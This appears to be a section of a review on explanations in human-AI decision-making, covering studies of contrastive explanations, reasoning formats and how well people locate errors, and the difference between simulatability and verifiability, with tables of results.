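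The researchers trained a simple model on the choices of laypeople who had worked without help, to predict the answer a person would likely give. A second model, trained on an exercise expert's choices, supplied the best answer. The system compared the two exercises' scores on intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences. The researchers controlled the AI's mistakes so that it was right 71.4% of the time.

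The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 with the help assigned to their group, and then another five alone. The results are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help | Correct with the AI's help | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
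| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | – | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% | 57% | 59% |

Contrastive explanations, which compared the model's answer with the one the system predicted the person would give, improved people's later skill by 8 percentage points compared with ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). This is less than half a question out of five, but people had practised on only 14 questions. Nobody has tested whether the gain lasts. The advantage over contrasts with a random alternative was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options, even if the system predicts the person's answer badly.

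Comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20% or repeatedly chose the same exercise, but they describe applying this rule only to the groups with AI help. The rule may have made those groups look better, though it doesn't favour one kind of explanation over another in the same way.

Contrastive explanations did not improve decisions while the AI was available. Accuracy was 56%, not significantly different from the 58% with ordinary explanations. Both groups would have reached 71.4% by accepting every recommendation. Contrastive explanations also did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was also wrong and usually less attractive, so comparing the two did not help people find the right exercise.

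Participants learned more about the true rule of the task, which Chen, Feng and colleagues call $f$. This knowledge could later help them judge a model's reasons, but the study did not test whether they got better at catching the AI's errors.

### How the reasoning is set out

A long answer can present the same reasoning as plain steps, a plan or a series of smaller questions. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 participants. GPT-5 wrote all the material for arithmetic problems, factual questions that require combining several documents, and logic puzzles. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then inserted one error into some of the reasoning.

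| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

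More people preferred the plan than any other format, but plain steps led participants to locate errors most accurately and raise the fewest false alarms, which are reports of an error in correct reasoning. Participants also rated plain steps the easiest to understand.

Some of these differences amount to only a few people or judgements. Thirteen people preferred plans and 11 preferred plain steps. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 5 mistakes in 26 judgements for plans and 2 in 26 for plain steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much larger and more convincing.

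Lim and colleagues also point out that participants rated the series of smaller questions best for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms, or reports of errors that didn't exist. The participants' opinion was roughly right, since they located 90.5% of the errors in that format. A reviewer who can easily recheck a suspicious step might accept the false alarms, but someone who discards every suspicious answer would lose good ones.

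Each format came from a different prompt, so the formats differed in wording and length as well as structure. It is therefore unclear whether plans in general make errors harder to find or only these particular plans did.

### Better decisions or better predictions of the model?

None of these experiments asked people to predict a model's output. Researchers have tested only whether ease of checking and access to evidence affect people's acceptance of answers. The experiment on formats tested whether people could find faults in written reasoning, which Lim and colleagues explicitly do not treat as a faithful record of the model's computation. Researchers have tested how contrast affects people's decisions and their own skill.

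*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) draws the same distinction between simulatability and verifiability. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions, for which they consider faithfulness largely irrelevant. For example, whether a route through a maze is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it. They accept that developers may need a faithful explanation to debug a model or to know whether it will work elsewhere.

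The features in this section, like stated probabilities, have mainly been tested as aids to decisions. The evidence on how well people predict a model concerns other features. Hong and Roth's participants made good use of a stated criterion that they could apply to the next question, though the researchers didn't vary this feature separately. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of concepts and found little effect on people's predictions.

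A field guide page next to the photograph would let a user of the grebe classifier check the species and reject many wrong answers. But the user wouldn't learn from it that the classifier relies on water, and would still expect the classifier to recognise a grebe in front of a forest.
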